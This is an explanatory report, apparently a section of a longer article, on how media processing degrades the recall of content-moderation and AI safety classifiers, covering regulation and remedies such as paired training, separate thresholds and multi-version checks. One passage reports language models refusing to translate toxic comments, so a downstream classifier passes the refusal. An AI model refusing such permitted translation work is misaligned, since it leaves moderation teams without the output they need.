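Under the draft in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026), assessors award 0, 1 or 5 points per question for the quality of the developer's evidence. A product needs at least 80% of the available points for performance metrics, 40% for each other objective, and 60% both overall and for each of four broader principles. The draft sets no minimum recall. One objective requires developers to monitor and report any degradation over time.

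The sample questions in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 8-9* (2026) require developers to supply the false positive rate. The false negative rate (100% minus recall) is only one example of other metrics they might supply. The fourth question on performance covers how characteristics of the input affect detection, such as image resolution, video bitrate, audio sample rate and text length. Developers get full marks for thorough tests across a wide range of these conditions.

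The five sample questions on performance are worth 25 points in total, and the pass mark is 80%, or 20 points. A developer could skip the question on input quality, the most relevant one here, and still pass by getting full marks on the other four. Ofcom may use different questions in the final scheme.

Ofcom considered a tougher approach, in which it or another assessor would test competing products on the same data, but left it out of its final advice. Its *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026) records some of the difficulties respondents raised. The National Crime Agency, for example, asked who would supply, check and legally store a test set containing real abuse images.

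The agency also suggested assessing processes from end to end, because several tools working together can affect the result. This would be a good way to check for benign degradation, since much of it happens in the platform's own software. When X made a related request, Ofcom replied that it accredits products before it knows which service might have to use them. It will consider independent compatibility tests later, when it plans an order against a particular platform.

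### Guidance and state laws in the United States

The US standards agency NIST has studied the monitoring problem but has not set a test for it. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a literature review and workshops with practitioners, who repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring methods. A summary by the consultancy iason lists difficulties in detecting drift, collecting reliable labels and combining logs from separate systems. Separate logs are a particular obstacle here because, if one team records codec changes and another records the classifier's verdicts, nobody may notice that recall fell on the day the codec changed.

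New state laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to developers of the most advanced AI models, not to moderation on ordinary platforms. They cover a guard model or activation probe only indirectly, when a developer's published safety framework relies on it to prevent catastrophic misuse. None appears to require a recall test. California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a drop in a guard's recall would not normally qualify unless it led to serious harm.

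### Should recall testing be mandatory?

Davy argues that precision corresponds to freedom of expression and recall to users' safety, both of which the DSA is supposed to protect. Large companies already calculate such figures for their own decisions. In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook urged it to publish its figures, and it replied that ambiguous cases would complicate the measurements. More than six years later, it still had not published them. Davy compares missed harm to unreported crime, with the important difference that platforms can sample everything that happens on their services.

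Leaving the decision to companies also gives them a reason not to measure recall. An operator that publishes a recall of 60% looks worse than a competitor that has never measured its own, even if the competitor's is 30%. Requiring every operator to report recall would remove that advantage.

The amount of labeling is a serious objection if the law requires operators to estimate recall from random samples of live traffic. In the earlier example with 61% recall, estimating the rate of missed harm to within 20% took 240,000 labels. Repeating this for each of the 24 official EU languages would take 5.8 million labels. At 30 seconds per label, that is 48,000 hours of work for one report. Better sampling might reduce it to about 14,000 hours, which a very large platform could manage but a small one could not.

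Better sampling would also expose reviewers to harmful material more often. In that example, about one in 2,500 randomly sampled unflagged items is harmful, compared with one in 40 of the items that a second model scores highly. Reviewers would see fewer items, but their work would be much more unpleasant.

Traffic sampling is harder to reconcile with privacy, because reviewers read unflagged messages and almost everyone who sent them has done nothing wrong. On an end-to-end encrypted service, the operator can't read the messages. The DSA also forbids governments to impose general monitoring duties on platforms, so a European requirement to test recall would have to avoid creating such a duty.

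These three objections apply much less to the paired tests described earlier. Testing 400 harmful items in each of the 24 languages would require 9,600 labelled items, which operators could reuse, and would not require private messages. Ambiguous cases would also matter less, because the original and its degraded copy normally have the same label. Paired tests would measure how much recall an operator loses through its own processing, but would not estimate the total harm it misses. Testing with child abuse images would still require special legal arrangements.

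Over-removal remains a risk with either kind of test. *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, SCL's republication of Smith's article, argues that tuning a tool to catch more illegal content usually produces more false positives, and that even a few can interfere disproportionately with lawful speech. An operator with a recall target could meet it by lowering the threshold instead of repairing the damage. In the worst case of the bell-curve example, the classifier would then flag more than a third of harmless items.

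A rule that limited only the drop in recall from originals to copies would have the same weakness, because a classifier that flags nearly everything would show almost no drop. Operators would therefore have to report the false positive rate alongside both recall figures. They also shouldn't choose the test themselves, since they could pick blatantly harmful items and compress them only mildly. A regulator or independent auditor would need to select the items and check that the test degrades them in the same way the live system does.

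## What prevents or limits the damage?

Training a classifier on degraded copies can recover much of the lost accuracy, mainly for the kinds of damage those copies contain. But training cannot restore evidence that conversion has destroyed, such as a word that a speech recognizer left out. In those cases, the operator has to give the classifier the original.

| Remedy | What it can fix | Main cost | Public tests |
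|---|---|---|---|
| Training on degraded copies | Reliance on cues that processing removes | Computing time for training | AI-image and AI-video detectors, a few text guards |
| Classifying the original | Evidence lost in conversion | A classifier for each medium or language | Speech and multilingual text |
| Checking several versions | Evidence missing from only one version | False alarms and computing time | AI-image detectors, guard models on split texts |
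| Sending poor input to a stronger check | Misses on items known to be poor | Delay, expense and privacy | Apparently none on safety classifiers |
| A threshold for each channel | Scores that shift in one channel | Data from every channel | Only indirect evidence |

### Training on clean and degraded pairs

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection*, tested the first remedy on a simple detector. A large pretrained model, DINOv2, turns each picture into 768 numbers, and a small classifier uses them to judge whether the picture is AI-generated. The researchers left DINOv2 unchanged and trained only the small classifier, on about 51,500 real photographs and as many generated pictures. For each picture, the training software does the following:

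1. It crops the picture to make a clean copy.
2. It makes a second copy and, half the time, degrades it with JPEG compression, blur, or shrinking and enlarging.
3. It runs the detector on both copies.
4. It adjusts the classifier to reduce

loss = E(clean) + E(degraded) + 0.5F + 0.1P.

E is the ordinary training error, which is high when the classifier gives the true label a low probability. F measures how much DINOv2's numbers differ between the two copies, and P measures how much the classifier's probabilities differ. When reducing P, the software treats the clean copy's probabilities as fixed, because otherwise the classifier could lower P by becoming equally unsure about both copies.

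The test used 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 pictures from each of nine generators, under eight kinds of damage: three JPEG qualities, three strengths of blur and two reductions in size. These are some of the accuracies, where guessing gives 50%:

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Paired training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Undamaged | 86.2% | 85.3% |
| JPEG quality 70 | 56.8% | 72.5% |
| JPEG quality 50 | 53.3% | 71.2% |
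| JPEG quality 30 | 52.3% | 69.5% |
| Reduced to a quarter of the width | 57.7% | 68.0% |
| Average of all eight kinds of damage | 64.0% | 73.1% |

The detector's accuracy on damaged pictures rose by 9.1 percentage points on average, and by 15.7 to 17.9 points under JPEG compression, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell by 0.9 points. It runs no slower than before, but it still misclassifies more than a quarter of damaged pictures.

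The pairing probably contributed little. Because DINOv2 never changes, training cannot affect F. The version with F but without P is therefore just training on labelled clean and degraded copies, and it averaged 70.7% under JPEG, against 71.1% for the full method. A version with P alone should match the full method, yet it averaged 72.9%. That 1.8-point difference must come from chance or some unreported detail, and it is about as large as any benefit of P.

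Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Robust AIGI Detection with LoRA-based Pairwise Training*, found that pairing had a similarly small effect in a model whose internal features could change. Training on clean and distorted copies gave an AUC of 0.879 on a public test set, and adding both pairing terms raised it to 0.893. More varied training pictures and a larger pretrained model brought it to 0.952.

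An operator can get most of the benefit by adding labelled, altered copies to the training set. The copies need no new labelling as long as the harm is still recognizable in them, but training takes longer. In *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025) varied the number of altered copies of each training picture. Average AUC on pictures from newer generators was 0.817 with one copy, 0.901 with four and 0.937 with sixteen.

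There is less evidence on what protects text classifiers. Kabir and colleagues got their classifier to work on all three written forms of Bangla by training it on all three. Pinneri and Louizos used consistency training on paraphrases, which removed about a third of the label flips among flagged responses.

### Damage that the training left out

All eight kinds of damage in Yang and colleagues' test also occurred in the training data, so the test didn't measure performance on unfamiliar damage. Gains there are likely to be smaller. For example, training on JPEG copies makes a classifier rely less on patterns that JPEG removes, but it may still rely on a cue that survives JPEG and is lost when the picture is cropped.

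*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) reported a discouraging early result. Networks trained to recognize objects in pictures with one type of random noise, either scattered black and white pixels or uniform noise, did little better than chance on the other type.

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) compared 512 combinations of training alterations on small photographs of everyday objects. For 12 of 15 kinds of test damage, error was clearly lower when at least some of the training alterations affected the picture similarly. Several well-known training methods did much worse on a new set of deliberately dissimilar damage, though some still helped a little. A small share of similar examples was enough, so an operator can cover many kinds of damage without training on each one often.

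Recent detectors cope better with distorted images. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used different sets of distortions for training, validation and testing. The best entry's AUC was 0.997 on clean pictures and 0.972 on distorted ones. The ninth-placed entry scored 0.995 on clean pictures but only 0.834 on distorted ones. Entrants had some idea of what distortions to expect because they could inspect earlier test pictures, and Xia and colleagues added distortions to their training after doing so. A few of the distortions were deliberate attacks.

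Pictures actually shared on social networks are a better test. In *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) sent 60,000 pictures through each of Facebook, X and Telegram. One detector, trained without JPEG compression, caught 92% of the faces generated by StyleGAN before sharing and 11% after they had been shared on Facebook. The most robust detector, trained with JPEG compression, caught 98% of the same shared faces. Yet Facebook sharing lowered its accuracy by 7 to 16 percentage points on five of the ten kinds of picture tested. Some of the added errors were false alarms, with the share of real portraits it wrongly flagged rising from 5% to 21%.

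No detector is best under all conditions. In *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), a new method had the highest average accuracy, 92.1%, over fourteen kinds and strengths of damage, but was less accurate than two competitors when pictures were half their original size or had a JPEG quality below 80. Haque and colleagues' training method made PatchCraft worse at quality 50 but improved another detector, AIDE, at every quality tested. Operators therefore have to test a remedy on their own classifier.

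### Copying real processing

The damage applied to training data should resemble what happens to real uploads. Pellegrini and colleagues compared three training recipes on test pictures that had gone through up to three rounds of JPEG compression. Training with the same repeated compression and mild alterations gave an average AUC of 0.933, compared with 0.923 for a single round and 0.901 for a heavier mix of generic alterations. The researchers had derived the best recipe from the test itself, an advantage an operator can also have because it knows its own software's settings. Xia and colleagues found that raising the strength of the simulated damage helped at first and then lowered performance.

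An operator can estimate the compression settings that other companies' apps use. In *Bridging the Gap*, Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025) uploaded fewer than 50 videos per resolution to a social network and downloaded the results. For each video, they compressed the original with increasingly strong H.264 settings until its bitrate was no higher than the downloaded copy's. They then applied the average setting for each resolution to other videos.

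They used these imitations to retrain four kinds of network that detect manipulated faces. The retrained detectors caught about as many shared fakes as detectors retrained on videos that had really gone through Facebook or YouTube. One type of fake on YouTube was an exception, possibly because the researchers kept every threshold at 0.5. Estimates based on few uploads worked less consistently, and a platform can change its settings at any time.

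### Classifying before conversion

If a speech recognizer deletes the only threatening word, the text classifier needs another source of evidence. For *Beyond Content*, Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 32,561 English clips and labelled where the toxicity lay. In 6,728 of the 16,232 toxic clips, it lay only in the voice, such as in a sexual or menacing tone. Even with perfect transcripts, a perfect text classifier would have no way to detect the toxicity in those clips, so its recall could not exceed 59%. Their audio classifier was 13% more accurate, in relative terms, than the strongest existing method they tested.

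The 59% figure does not describe ordinary voice chat, because the researchers deliberately included many such clips. Some were harmless sentences that speech software read in a suggestive or frightening voice. In real TikTok traffic, Ye and colleagues found that audio clearly improved detection of sexual violations but helped little with violence. An and colleagues found that transcripts worked better than audio when the words themselves were hateful.

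Classifying audio directly can also be faster than transcribing it first. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* reports that transcribing and then classifying takes 250 to 320 milliseconds, a delay long enough to matter in a live conversation.

Translation is the main exception to the rule of classifying first. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by Meta researchers, compared classifying comments in their original language with translating them into English first. Translation did better in 13 of 16 languages when no available classifier had been trained on similar data in that language, but in only 3 of 7 when one had. It helped more when the translations were better. These results compare the best combination of models for each language, and there were more combinations with translation to choose from. Translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when the researchers used one fixed classifier for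 the original text.

A sensible design keeps the original message even if the classifier reads a converted version. Reviewers can then listen to a doubtful voice message, and auditors can compare verdicts on the recording and the transcript. Summaries should likewise link to the messages they came from. Privacy is likely to be a bigger obstacle than storage, since a million ten-second voice messages at 16 kilobits per second take up only about 20 gigabytes.

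### Checking several versions

A system can also run a classifier on each version and flag the item if any check finds harm. If each of k independent checks has a false positive rate a, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ.

If five independent checks each have a 1% false positive rate and any one of them can flag an item, the combined false positive rate is 4.9%. In a million items, of which 0.1% are harmful, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 with one check to 49,000 with five. Real checks often make the same mistakes, so the increase is usually smaller, but so is the gain in recall.

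Two independent checks can keep the combined false-positive rate at 1% if each uses a stricter threshold that allows 0.5%. In the bell-curve example, the stricter threshold reduces the share of harmful items each check catches from 90% to 85% when the evidence is intact. If damage lowers the transcript's score by two standard deviations but leaves the recording intact, the two checks together still catch at least 85%, whereas a check of the transcript alone would catch less than a quarter. Checking both versions is therefore worthwhile if severe damage is common and usually affects only one of them.

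Another option is to combine evidence from the transcript and the audio in one score. In preliminary experiments on Urdu, Arshad and colleagues found that transcription errors lowered F1 by 8.4% and that adding an audio classifier to the transcript-based one raised it by 2.3%. However, *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) describes a case in which the model judged a speaker's emotion correctly from either the faulty transcript or the audio alone, but wrongly from both together, because the transcription error made the two conflict.

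Scoring several views of the same picture does not always make a classifier more accurate. When Pellegrini and colleagues averaged scores from five crops with the score for the whole picture, AUC did not measurably improve for two large models and fell by 0.02 to 0.03 for two smaller ones. In the NTIRE competition, a single model trained only on distorted pictures reached an AUC of 0.873 on distorted test pictures, while an ensemble of six models, each scoring eight versions of a picture, reached 0.860. The second-placed entry reached 0.972, but its two models processed only 2.2 pictures per second on an Nvidia A100 chip. At that speed, processing 100 million pictures a day would require more than 500 such chips.

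A long text can be split into overlapping windows that the classifier scores separately. If the classifier accepts 512 tokens and each window starts 384 tokens after the previous one, any passage of up to 128 tokens lies entirely within at least one window. A cut therefore can't separate a threat from its target when both fall within such a passage. A text of 10,000 tokens needs 26 windows instead of the 20 it would need without overlap. At a false positive rate of 1% per window, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 23% if the windows were independent. Overlapping windows reduce misses but increase false alarms, as does taking the highest token score in a probe. Chen and colleagues found this tradeoff with guard models. A stronger model can check each flagged window together with the surrounding text.

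### Poor input and missing scores

Checking every input twice takes extra computation, so an operator may prefer to recheck only those that look unreliable. A speech recognizer can output a confidence score for each word. If "hurt" was almost as likely as "dirt", the system can classify both versions of the transcript. But recognizers also produce fluent sentences that nobody spoke, so a measure of reliability that does not depend on the recognizer is useful too.

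*A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) assessed transcription quality with software that examined only the sound. The software marked a clip as difficult if it had little detectable speech, weak or noisy speech, too much distortion from clipped peaks, or long silences. A moderation system could make the same checks before transcription. For pictures, it can read the JPEG settings from the file, but these describe only the latest compression, so it should also look for blur and block edges in the picture itself.

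Sending low-quality inputs to a stronger model can catch items that a rule based on classifier scores misses. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, only prompts with middling scores went to the stronger model. If a threat loses its decisive word in a noisy recording, it may score too low to be forwarded. A rule based on quality would forward it because the recording was noisy.

Poor-quality voice messages could be sent to a stronger model that listens to the recording. There seem to be no public tests of such quality-based routing on safety classifiers, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose 20% of messages are poor, and the classifier catches 40% of threats in those and 85% in the rest. If threats are equally common in both groups, overall recall is 76%. If the stronger model catches 70% of threats in the poor messages, overall recall rises to 82%. If it costs 50 times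 as much per message, the total cost rises elevenfold. Giving it only the garbled transcript would save money but might not improve recall at all.

When a classifier returns no score, the system should record a failure, try again, and then send the message to another model or a person. In live chat, the message may have to go out before this second check, but the system can still remove it afterwards.

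The Meta researchers found that language models sometimes refuse to translate toxic comments. A classifier that receives the polite English refusal instead of the comment would probably pass it. Automatic detection of refusals made no errors in the checked samples for Thai and German, but for Levantine Arabic only 40% of the detected refusals were real. Further training on translation stopped the refusals in the manually checked samples, though it could make toxicity detection less accurate in languages with little training data.

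### Separate thresholds and unequal protection

When a codec lowers all scores on voice messages, a lower threshold for that channel can restore both error rates. To set a 1% false positive rate, the operator scores a sample of harmless items from the channel and picks the score that 1% of them exceed. With 5,000 items, about 50 lie above that score, so the true false positive rate will usually be between 0.7% and 1.3%. The operator still needs harmful items to measure recall at the new threshold.

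Image detectors provide indirect evidence that setting a separate threshold for degraded inputs could help. When Yang and colleagues tested the detector B-Free on mildly blurred pictures, its accuracy fell from 90.1% to 85.4%, but its AUC barely changed, from 0.987 to 0.985. The detector still ranked the pictures almost as well, so a different threshold would probably have recovered most of the lost accuracy. Paired training raised accuracy by 10.3 points on pictures reduced to a quarter of their width, but AUC rose only from 0.681 to 0.714, so a separate threshold might have achieved part of that gain without retraining.

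A person should approve each new threshold, because automatic recalibration can fail without warning, as it did for three of the four classifiers in Leong's test. A separate threshold also can't recover lost evidence. In the bell-curve example, if damage lowers only the scores of harmful messages, by one standard deviation, the operator can either keep the false positive rate at 1%, in which case recall falls to 61%, or restore 90% recall and wrongly flag 9% of harmless messages.

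That choice raises a fairness problem when the damaged channel mostly serves people with a particular accent, a less widely spoken language or an old phone. Threats within that group are more likely to get through under the old threshold, while the new one makes its members nine times as likely as others to have a harmless message flagged. Sending poor recordings to human reviewers can also burden one group more than others. If the rule selects 5% of most people's messages but 30% of one group's, strangers listen to that group's private messages six times as often.

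A rule based on measured sound quality rather than a speaker's language or accent avoids treating everyone in a group alike, but it may still burden mainly that group. The operator should therefore compare recall, false alarms, delays and human review between groups after introducing the rule.

Better input can reduce both kinds of error at once. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) tested seven transcription systems on four videos of people with non-standard American English accents. Average word error rates ranged from 17% to 31%, but the best system differed from video to video. Whisper's error rate was 12% on one video and 30% on another, where Zoom and YouTube each had 19%. For some speakers, trying a second transcription system may therefore help more than any change to the classifier's threshold.
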